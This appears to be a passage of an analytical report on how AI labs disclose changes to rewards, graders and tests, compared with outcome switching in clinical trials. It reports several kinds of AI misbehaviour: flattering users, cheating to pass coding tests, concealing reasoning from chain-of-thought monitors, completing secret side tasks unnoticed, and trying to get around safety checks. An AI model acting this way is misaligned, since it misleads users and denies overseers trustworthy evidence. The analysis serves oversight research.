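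The safety tests that could have blocked the launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's behaviour specification discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the good test results against a few people's unease and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

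The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI gave some details that week and published the full account on 2 May.

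Users discovered this problem in their own conversations, without a change log. A note on 24 April about the thumbs-up signal might have helped them explain it sooner. Notice before the launch would have been more useful. A reviewer who knew that OpenAI had started rewarding approval, and that no release test measured flattery, would have had reason to ask whether the model had become more flattering. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch.

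### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

The second case took much longer to explain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. In November 2025 users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

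With GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a bigger increase. This time OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in conversations where the user had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the pattern of goblin and gremlin mentions. To find the other causes, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs on the same task that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with these creatures higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets, so OpenAI had been unknowingly rewarding the mentions.

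OpenAI had applied that signal only in training with the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without them. It thinks that the habit transferred, and that reusing the model's own outputs as training examples then reinforced it. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the tics. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

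In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause of the goblin mentions. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

The model's mentions of goblins did little harm, but the way they spread is worrying. A reward meant for one response in forty changed the model's style everywhere, and the habit continued after both the personality and the reward were gone. People caught it because "goblin" is an odd word and easy to count. If the reward had favoured slightly overconfident answers instead, people might have taken much longer to notice.

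A log entry would not have predicted any of this, because OpenAI did not know what else the reward favoured and could only have written that it had added one for a playful, nerdy style. The entry would have been more useful in November, when people were already looking for a cause. A record of which models' outputs OpenAI was reusing to train the next model would also have helped, because readers could have seen that GPT-5.5 might inherit the habit. OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April, about five months after the first count.

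### Why it matters whether a grader can see the chain of thought

Labs use chains of thought to catch misbehaviour that is hard to see in a finished answer. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI gave a model partly finished code and told it to make all the tests pass. A second model monitored its reasoning, actions and final output. During training, the first model discovered two cheats that worked in nearly all the tasks. The monitor was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests.

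Suppose the grader that sets the reward reads the model's reasoning and lowers the score when the model writes about cheating. The model can then raise its score by no longer cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. If training leads it to cheat without writing about it, a monitor that reads the reasoning will report fewer problems even though the model behaves no better. Many safety researchers therefore want labs to keep chains of thought away from the graders used in training.

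Users would not notice this kind of damage, although they did notice the flattery and goblins. The model might seem normal or even better behaved while the lab's evidence about it became less reliable.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April with Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's chain of thought. The error affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task), all in operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases a reward model also had access to the reasoning. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6, which had been out for about two months, and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

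Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed the final Mythos Preview model, but thought it might have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without revealing its reasoning. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate on transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% to about 3.8%. Anthropic called this change modest but notable and did not attribute it to the error. A more capable model might have improved anyway. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train a similar model without the error.

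Anthropic wrote that this and other mistakes did not pose significant safety risks at the model's level of ability but reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

Critics were more troubled by the repetition than by the error itself. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counted at least two independent accidents. In an earlier one, graders had seen the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to prevent this.

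Redwood argued that someone who read 100 random examples of what the reward system received would probably have caught the larger error, if they knew what to look for. About eight of the 100 would have contained a chain of thought, and the chance that none would is roughly one in 4,000. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. Redwood guessed that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 would have taken a few hours of work, and that a process to catch most such faults before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It admitted it was speculating about what had happened inside the company.

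Redwood also gave Anthropic credit for reporting the error, and noted that the company's safety case did not rely much on reading chains of thought. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, suspected that Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's mainly because of other effects of their training.

The risk update also contains a good example of a lab disclosing a deliberate change. After early internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised the model for gaining more access than it should have, for destructive clean-up and for exceeding its instructions. Anthropic explained why it added these tasks and how it kept them different from its tests, so that the model would not just learn to pass the tests. Outsiders can use this explanation to judge later test results, and it reveals very little to competitors.

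### OpenAI's disclosure

In the same article, Redwood congratulated OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought free of this kind of pressure. By May, OpenAI had built a system to detect such grading automatically, run it over past training, and discovered that graders had read the reasoning of several recent models. Redwood had missed this even though its researchers follow the subject closely and had heard from people at OpenAI that staff were working hard to prevent such grading, so other outsiders had little chance of noticing it.

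OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research before publication. According to Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Instant was also affected.

OpenAI looked for harm in three ways. It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measured difference in their scores. It tracked how well a monitor could work out the model's behaviour from its chain of thought, and this stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. It also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on that measure. It ran experiments to see how much grading it takes to change a chain of thought. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples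 than any of the released models, and the properties OpenAI studied did not change substantially.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI that the damage was probably small. It wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. It remained worried about rare but important reasoning.

Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored (15 in every million attempts overall). If the grader marked those attempts down, the model could learn to stop mentioning it without otherwise changing its reasoning. OpenAI's measurements might not detect this. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ slightly, and that variation would hide a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning. Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed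 something like this at perhaps 3%.

Whether such weak pressure could matter depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. Redwood called this the most important fact missing from the post. It roughly guessed that the training might have covered ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Even 1% of the 1.5% that the faulty grader scored would then be 1.5 billion tokens. A small percentage in a public log could therefore involve more training than most published experiments on the subject, and only someone with confidential access could find out.

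Review before publication improved the disclosure, since OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Readers still have to trust OpenAI on several points. Redwood wrote that the post would be "absolutely not convincing" to someone who assumed OpenAI was reporting selectively.

Redwood also warned against focusing too much on this one mistake. Training on final answers can change how a model reasons, even if no grader sees the reasoning. Later models can also pick up bad habits from the outputs of earlier ones. This is probably how goblins reached GPT-5.5. A habit of leaving things out could spread the same way, and it would be harder to notice than a strange word.

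### The technique behind GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the company had improved the model with a method called recurrent depth, which could make it reveal less of its thinking. Recurrent depth changes the model's architecture, not its rewards or graders, but changes to those raise the same concern.

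Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, explains how recurrent depth works. An ordinary language model passes text through a stack of layers once for each token it writes, so it has to write out a long line of reasoning and read it back. With recurrent depth, some layers process the same material several times before the model writes anything. This can save a lot of computing power, but the intermediate steps are numbers that people can't read.

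The first reactions were severe. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) quotes Greenblatt's view that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler wrote that OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

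Within hours OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" and promised more details later. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post, argued that this was reassuring, because running 32 layers twice gives a model no more room for hidden reasoning than running 64 layers once. But Greenblatt pointed out that OpenAI might be able to easily increase the number of loops. He asked whether it could, whether Astra was already unusually good at hidden reasoning, and whether the design would make much deeper models more attractive in future.

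OpenAI answered part of this in the system card. It reported that Astra could do far more than earlier models without writing down its reasoning, and was also much better at controlling what it wrote. When told to follow an arbitrary rule in its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at similar chain-of-thought lengths.

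OpenAI did not know why. It was "fairly confident" that no grader had put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and "quite confident" that architecture changes had not caused the greater control. The control had grown during reinforcement learning, which had not happened in the same way with earlier models. OpenAI did not name recurrent depth or give the number of loops in its explanation. The public therefore got detailed measurements of the decline but very little to check OpenAI's account of the causes against.

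Pachocki had himself co-authored a 2025 paper urging developers to report on this subject, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a specific figure for developers to disclose, an estimate of how many steps of reasoning a model can take in sequence without writing anything readable. A lab could probably publish that number without revealing the model's design.

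### Whether a log entry would have helped

| Case | Who noticed | How long disclosure took | Would a log entry at the time have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | Users and OpenAI, within days | 8 days from the start of the rollout | Yes, especially for a reviewer before launch |
| Goblins | Users and OpenAI staff | About 5 months from the first count | Only in tracing the cause |
| Anthropic's graders see reasoning | Anthropic | About 2 months from the release of Opus 4.6 | No, because nobody knew of the error |
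| OpenAI's graders see reasoning | OpenAI, with an automated scan | About 2 months from the release of GPT-5.4 | No, for the same reason |
| Astra's architecture | Journalists | 2 days before release, and only in part | Yes, but only if the log covered architecture |

A change log records only the changes a lab meant to make, so it would have missed both cases in which graders received the chain of thought by mistake. Labs could catch such errors by regularly checking what their graders receive, but they would also need to report what they found. Anthropic's smaller accident with Opus 4.6 shows why reporting matters. The company disclosed it in the model's system card, which gave readers good reason to ask whether Anthropic had checked the rest of its training.

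For the deliberate changes, notice would mostly have helped people find causes. That is less useful than prevention, but it would still have helped with the goblins, since OpenAI began training another model before it understood the problem. The table may also make the labs look better than they are, because in four of the five cases they eventually chose to explain what had happened, and nobody outside can count the cases they missed or kept to themselves.

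### How recent system cards handle changed tests

Labs are more open about changes to the graders and tests they use before release. In the Astra system card, OpenAI repeated its warning against comparing new scores with those in older cards. It also added a dated change log, which had six entries by the end of September.

The best of these involves five tests of whether a model respects restrictions and is honest with users. OpenAI updated the tests slightly in September, when it added two smaller models to the card. It then ran the new versions on Astra and older models, so readers can compare all of them on the same tests. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a safety check in 5% of attempts in the original version of one test and 7.3% in the updated version, while Astra never tried in either version.

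OpenAI did not explain what it changed in the tests, so readers can't tell why Sol's figure rose. The new tests may have been harder, or the difference may be chance. Sol may also have changed, since OpenAI cautions that its comparison scores can come from a later version of a model than the one it launched.

OpenAI was much more precise about its health tests, in which longer answers tend to score higher. It corrects for this by subtracting a fixed number of points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adding points for shorter answers. On the test for clinicians, it subtracts 1.47 points per 500 characters. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2, so the penalty is about 3.5 points and the adjusted score is 64.7, as OpenAI reports.

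This rule can change which model scores higher. Before the adjustment, the new GPT-6 Sol scored 59.5 on the clinicians' test, compared with 64.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. After the adjustment, GPT-6 Sol led by 60.8 to 60.5. Readers who think the penalty is too harsh or too lenient can still see its effect, because OpenAI published the rule, both sets of scores and the average lengths.

Other entries are less useful. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores because of a "misconfiguration", without giving the old scores or explaining the mistake in the log. It also revised its section on how often models reason about being graded or monitored and, to avoid confusion, removed a chart comparing measures. It warned that its figures for such reasoning during training might not be comparable with those in earlier cards. This is honest, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether the reasoning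 is becoming more or less common, which affects how far they can trust the other tests.

Anthropic also sometimes revises old scores. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section called "Previous model scores update" among its tests of how well models work on their own. These updates have no common format, so readers have to look for them in each card.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the most systematic survey of what AI companies disclose, suggests that openness in general is declining. Companies scored an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. They usually disclose the results of tests for abilities and risks, but are less open about their methods. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that the whole industry is opaque about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the resulting impact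 on society. Post-training and change logs are not on that list, though this doesn't mean that companies disclose them well.

The index's averages are also hard to compare across years, because in 2025 it added new criteria and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. These changes may account for some of the 18-point fall. Part of the decline is real, since Meta released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model, but the two averages alone can't show how much.

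## What clinical trials show about recording changed endpoints

Medical researchers have struggled with changed tests for much longer than AI labs have. When they plan a clinical trial, they choose the measurements that will show whether a treatment works, called endpoints or outcomes. A primary outcome decides the main result, and secondary outcomes add detail. Researchers sometimes change outcomes after the trial has started, often for good reasons. Medicine's reporting rules allow this if the researchers disclose and explain the change, which is roughly what supporters of a public record want from AI labs.

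### How choosing a measure late produces false positives

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. A drug that does nothing therefore has a 5% chance of a significant result on any one outcome. If researchers measure ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one significant result is much higher:

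1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

This 40% includes chance results that make the drug look harmful. The chance that at least one outcome makes a useless drug look helpful is about 22%, compared with 2.5% for a single outcome. Researchers who see the data and then report whichever outcome looks best will find many benefits that aren't real, even if their calculations are correct.

In practice the inflation is smaller, because real outcomes are rarely independent. A patient whose blood pressure falls, for example, is also less likely to have a stroke. But researchers can report even a single outcome in several ways. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, ask researchers to specify what they will measure and when, whether they will use the final value or the change since the start, and how they will combine patients' results (for example, as an average or as the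 proportion who reach some threshold). With three possible dates and two options for each of the last two choices, researchers could report blood pressure alone in 12 ways.

Researchers who pre-specify an outcome give up the freedom to choose one after seeing the results. When they don't pre-specify, selective reporting can mislead doctors. Catalog of Bias, a reference site on errors in health research, cites an analysis of 42 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. All 42 had found significant effects, but eight were no longer significant after the analysts adjusted for selective reporting.

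### What researchers have to record

Trial registries are public databases where researchers list the outcomes they plan to measure before a trial starts. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, the best-known registry. In 2005 an international committee of medical editors made registration a condition of publication in its members' journals, and a 2007 law required it for many American trials. Researchers can update an entry at any time, but the registry keeps the earlier versions with their dates, so anyone can see what changed.

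CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a checklist for reporting trials. Researchers using the current version should report important changes made after a trial began, including any outcomes they had not pre-specified, and give their reasons. The checklist doesn't specify which outcomes to measure or prohibit changing them.

Hopewell and colleagues also want researchers to say when they made each change. In a blinded trial, the people involved don't know which patients are getting the treatment. A change made before anyone breaks the blinding carries less risk of bias than one made afterwards, when researchers may already know which outcome favours the treatment. In trials with an adaptive design, researchers decide in advance which changes they may make and on what evidence, but they still have to report those changes and separate them from unplanned ones.

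### The COMPare project

In late 2015 a team based at the University of Oxford tested whether leading journals enforced these rules. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial published over six weeks in five journals that CONSORT listed as endorsing its guidelines. For each trial, the team compared the published report with the outcomes that the researchers had fixed before starting. It took these outcomes from a public protocol (the detailed plan for a trial) or, if there was none, from a registry. If the researchers had declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported, whatever the reason for the change.

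Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one undeclared discrepancy. The researchers correctly reported 76% of their pre-specified primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without identifying them as new, an average of more than five per trial, and declared only 14% of all their additions.

The figure of 58 may overstate the problem, because the average trial had 12 secondary outcomes and leaving one out of the report was enough to count as a discrepancy. More seriously, 13 trials left out at least one primary outcome entirely. The team did not judge whether any of the discrepancies changed a trial's conclusions.

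The team wrote a letter to the journal about each of the 58 trials:

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after an average of 150 days |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 online, 2 of them also in print |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online only |
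| Total | 67 | 58 | 23 |

Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". They said they lacked the space to report every outcome, although their 22 trials added 63 new outcomes without declaring them. They also pointed out that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which took the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial.

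*JAMA*'s editors said they would not ordinarily consider letters that only pointed out missing secondary outcomes or differences from a registry. Editors at *Annals* argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". That is a good reason to let researchers change an outcome, which CONSORT already does, but not a reason to leave the change unreported. The *Annals* editors also preferred protocols to registry entries, which they considered too vague and outdated to rely on. This may be fair, but none of their five trials had a publicly available pre-trial protocol.

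Even experts can make mistakes in these comparisons. The *New England Journal* gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of a hepatitis C trial. According to Goldacre and colleagues, all six criticisms were wrong. In one, the editors confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

Twenty teams of trial researchers replied to the 23 published letters. In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) concluded that nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. Some researchers wrote about how hard trials are to run, or objected to the project's "focus on the negative aspects of published studies". One team said its paper had announced that the cost results would appear later, but COMPare found no such announcement.

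The researchers who ran PATHWAY-2, a trial of blood pressure drugs, said they had listed all their reported outcomes on ClinicalTrials.gov before anyone saw which patients had received which drug. If so, they could not have picked the outcomes that made a drug look best. But they had listed different outcomes at different times, and the CONSORT reporting guidelines require researchers to declare changes made after a trial starts. Readers need to know about a change to ask whether the researchers had seen the results when they made it.

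COMPare was a party to these arguments, so its judgments of the replies need some caution. Its counts are easier to trust because the team published its working for every trial, which let hostile editors and researchers look for mistakes. The team knew of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies it had identified. It also disclosed that it had added two outcomes to its own study at the end.

COMPare led to few corrections. The *BMJ* formally corrected one trial, and *Annals* corrected a statement that a trial's protocol was available on request, after the company behind the trial told COMPare that the protocol was confidential. In April 2016 *Annals* began requiring researchers to submit protocols for publication with their trials, though it said it had planned this before COMPare complained. The team had hoped to continue monitoring the journals but gave up because the work took so long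 and editors rejected most of the letters.

### How often researchers admit to a change

Larger studies have found the same reluctance. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) examined the registry histories of 1,746 trials at German university medical centres. In 393 of them (23%), researchers changed a primary outcome in the registry after the trial had started. In 142 (8%), they made a major change, meaning they added or dropped a primary outcome or swapped it with a secondary one. An earlier conference abstract by the same team, *A Comprehensive Assessment of Changes to Prespecified Trial Outcomes*, reported changes "of some kind" in 33.9% of 1,747 trials, but the analysis was unfinished, so the later figures are a better guide.

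The team also read the published results of a random sample of 292 trials and found that 161 had changed a primary outcome at some point. In 41 of those, the researchers had already edited the registry entry, so its latest version matched the publication. A reader who checked only the current entry, and not its history, would have thought that the researchers had kept to their plan. Across the full set of trials, 8% changed the registered primary outcome after the results were published.

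Researchers have found similar behaviour in COVID-19 trials (*Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*) and in cohort studies, which compare treated and untreated people without assigning the treatment at random (*Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions*, published by the *BMJ*). Hopewell and colleagues cite two older sets of trials, from Denmark and Canada.

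| Studies examined | Changed a primary outcome | Mentioned or explained it in the report |
|---|---|---|
| 102 Danish trials | 62% | None |
| 48 Canadian trials | 40% | None |
| 292 German trials | 161 (55%) | 2 |
| 212 Covid-19 trials | 104 (49%) | 16 |
| 124 cohort studies | 60 (48%) | 2 |

These studies define a change differently, so the figures in the middle column are only roughly comparable. Those in the last column are more consistent. Even in the study with the highest rate, researchers explained about one change in seven.

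Many of the changes were harmless. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* reports changes of at least moderate importance in 51 of 54 trials, but the most common kind made a definition clearer or more specific. Other changes were more convenient for the researchers. Of the 57 cohort studies where the direction of the switch was clear, 44 switched in favour of a significant result. An earlier review of trials found this in about half the cases.

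It can also be hard to tell whether an outcome has changed. When two of Holst's reviewers compared publications with their registry entries, they agreed only moderately often before discussing them. The researchers who made a change would have found it much easier to identify, which is a practical reason to require them to flag it.

Practice may be improving. In the German study, the odds of a change within the registry fell by about a quarter with each later year of registration. Hopewell and colleagues also cite evidence that trials are reported better in journals that endorse CONSORT. Still, researchers have been clearly required to explain changed outcomes for years and have mostly not done so. Registries have worked better than this requirement because they let other people find changes that researchers left out.

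### Whether registration changed the results

If researchers used to pick their outcomes after seeing the data, registration should have made positive results rarer. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked for this in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%).

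Researchers had registered all the later trials before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones. Seven of the earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some measure related to heart disease other than the primary outcome. If those researchers could have made that measure the primary outcome, about half of the later trials might have looked successful, close to the rate among the earlier ones.

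This pattern can't show that registration caused the decline, because every registered trial came from the later period and every unregistered one from the earlier period. Anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the difference, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add much, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin found that researchers compared treatments with a placebo about as often in both periods, so tougher comparisons probably don't explain the decline.

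Another problem is that 12 of the 25 later trials began before 1997, the year of the law that created ClinicalTrials.gov. Registration there could not have committed those trials to specific outcomes before they started, although their protocols may have. The study makes it more plausible that choosing outcomes late had inflated the earlier success rate, but it provides little evidence of how much the registry contributed to the decline. COMPare's results from 2015 also show that registration did not stop researchers from switching outcomes.

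### A changed endpoint that people could check

ACTT-1, a trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir in hospital patients with Covid-19, is a good example of how to change an outcome. It began in February 2020, when doctors knew very little about the disease. *Efficacy and harms of remdesivir for the treatment of COVID-19* traces the changes through the public registry. At first the primary outcome was each patient's condition on day 15, rated on a seven-point scale. On 20 March the researchers switched to an eight-point scale. Two days later, the trial's statisticians recommended using patients' recovery time instead.

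Researchers changed the primary endpoint of a Covid-19 trial of remdesivir when only 72 patients had joined. The statisticians did not know which patients were receiving the drug, and there were no interim results to look at. Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues (2025) explain in *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* that evidence from outside the trial suggested Covid-19 could last longer than expected. A single check on day 15 might therefore have come too early to show a benefit. The researchers kept the original measure as a secondary outcome and reported the results for both measures.

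Patients on remdesivir recovered in a median of 10 days, compared with 15 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch. They also did better on the measure the researchers had originally chosen. A sceptical reader can check when the researchers changed the measure, what they knew at the time, and whether the original measure would have led to a different conclusion.

### The dispute over recovery in the PACE trial

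PACE was a British trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome in 641 patients. Its investigators concluded in 2011 that cognitive behaviour therapy and graded exercise therapy, in which patients gradually become more active, improved fatigue and physical function more than the alternatives they tested. Much of the later argument was about how many patients had recovered.

The protocol defined recovery by patients' scores for fatigue and physical function, their own rating of overall improvement, and whether they still met the definitions of the illness. In 2013 the investigators published recovery rates based on a looser definition. *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome*, a critical reanalysis, gives those rates as 22% for each of the two therapies and 7% for the control group.

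The change was large. According to *The Draft Report by the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Healthcare*, another critical article, the physical function score that patients needed for recovery fell from 85 to 60, while the highest score at which they could enter the trial rose from 60 to 65. A patient who scored 62 throughout could therefore be ill enough to join the trial and already meet this part of the recovery definition. The article overstates the problem when it describes such patients as ill and recovered at the same time, because they also had to meet the other parts of the definition. The overlap is still strange for a definition of recovery, and the article reports a similar one for fatigue.

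The investigators said that they had made the change "before the analysis occurred". Their critics found no record of the change from before the final publication, and no published evidence that the trial's oversight committee had approved it. The date matters more than it would in a blinded trial because patients and therapists in PACE knew which treatment each patient was getting, so investigators could have formed an impression of the results before anyone analysed them. There is no evidence that this influenced the new definition, but readers can't rule it out.

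In *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome* (Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder, 2019), three of the investigators rejected criticisms of the trial and defended their original conclusions. Wilshire and Kindlon (2019) replied in *Response* that the evidence for both therapies was weak when they used the protocol's outcomes and analyses. They thought the investigators treated the protocol as a preliminary plan that they could improve, while the critics treated it as a contract.

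CONSORT is closer to the investigators' position on this point because it allows researchers to improve their plans, though they should report when and why they did so. If PACE's record had been as clear as ACTT-1's, its critics could have concentrated on whether the new definition of recovery was good. They might still have rejected it, since making a decision early and documenting it well doesn't ensure that it is right.

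### What carries over to AI labs

Like the companies and universities that run clinical trials, AI labs choose the measure, run the test and benefit from a favourable result. The medical evidence suggests that people in this position often change their measures and seldom mention it, even at respected institutions. Many of the researchers who responded to COMPare seemed to sincerely believe that they had done nothing wrong. A lab's good intentions are therefore a weak reason to expect it to voluntarily disclose every change to its graders.

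Anyone who compares a system card only with the lab's current framework could miss an earlier edit, just as a reader of the latest registry entry would have missed the changes in those 41 German trials. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps old versions of an entry whether or not the researchers want them public, but no independent registry does this for the tests that labs use to make release decisions. Anthropic keeps a change log for its policy, but on its own website.

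Labs also publish their own system cards, so no editor can refuse to print one that leaves out a change. This difference from clinical trials may matter less than it seems. Editors persuaded researchers to register their trials, but COMPare found that editors often failed to check whether the published outcomes matched the registered ones.

AI labs have a large advantage over trial researchers because they can re-score stored answers months later. The ACTT-1 researchers could switch to a new measure and still report the old one because they were collecting data for both. But researchers who think of a better blood test after the patients have gone home usually can't go back and run it. Labs therefore have less excuse than trial researchers for publishing results that readers can't compare.

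### Where the comparison fails

A trial's sponsor usually hopes to find an effect, whereas a lab testing for dangerous abilities usually hopes not to find them. The 40% calculation doesn't carry over directly, because a lab that runs ten tests is more likely to get an alarming result by chance. The risk is that the lab will then decide that the alarming test doesn't count.

Take a model that really is above a lab's threshold, and five independent tests that each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing it. (These numbers are invented.) The chance of clearing the model by mistake depends on how the lab uses the tests:

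| How the lab decides | Chance of wrongly clearing the model |
|---|---|
| It relies on one test that it chose in advance | 20% |
| It relies on whichever test it likes after seeing all five results | 67% |
| It clears the model only if all five tests do | 0.03% |

Running more tests can make a lab's decision much safer or much less safe. In practice, labs weigh several results together, so they fall between the last two rows, and outsiders can't tell where unless they know which tests the lab discounted and when. Real tests also tend to be wrong in the same cases, which would bring all three figures closer together.

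A drug company that measures blood pressure badly will probably find it harder to prove that its drug works, so it has a reason to measure well. In AI safety testing, however, weak testing conditions make a model look less dangerous. A closer parallel in medicine is the non-inferiority trial, where researchers try to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one, and careless measurement can help them by hiding a difference. An AI lab's record of changed graders would therefore need to cover changed testing conditions as well.

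A model keeps changing during training, whereas a drug normally stays the same during a trial. A lab may test many versions of a model, and if it releases the first one that scores below a threshold, that version may have passed by chance. Trial statisticians partly address the problem of repeated looks at results by demanding stronger evidence. In a simulated trial based on ACTT-1, Yarahmadi and colleagues allowed for both repeated looks and a change of endpoint. At the third look, the new endpoint had to show a benefit of at least 2.09 standard errors, rather than the usual 1.96 for a single test. Their method assumes that the treatment stays the same between looks, so a lab couldn't simply apply it to successive versions of a model. To judge a passing score, readers would at least need to know how many versions the lab had tested.

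Blinding is also harder for labs to copy. The statisticians who changed ACTT-1's outcome had not seen any results, whereas the staff who replace a grader may already know how the new model scored under the old one. A lab could ask people who have not seen the scores to choose the grader. If people grade the answers, the lab could mix the old and new models' answers and remove the labels. Neither step would require the lab to keep using a bad test, which was Anthropic's worry when it stopped specifying its tests in advance.

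The comparison is weakest for reward models. An endpoint measures what a treatment did, just as a grader used in testing measures what a model can do. A reward signal is used to train the model, so changing it is more like changing the recipe for a drug. Under CONSORT, researchers should also report changes to the treatment and describe it in enough detail for others to repeat it. But the studies of outcome switching are about measurements, so they support disclosing changes to release thresholds and to the graders used in testing much more strongly than they support disclosing changes to reward models.

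## Whether disclosure helps models and attackers game the graders

Publishing the details of an AI grader is riskier than publishing a clinical trial's endpoint, because people who know how the grader scores answers can tune a model to suit it. A model trained on published text could also learn these details without anyone intending it. If a grader checks dangerous work, its instructions may help someone do that work.

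### People who tune a model to a known test

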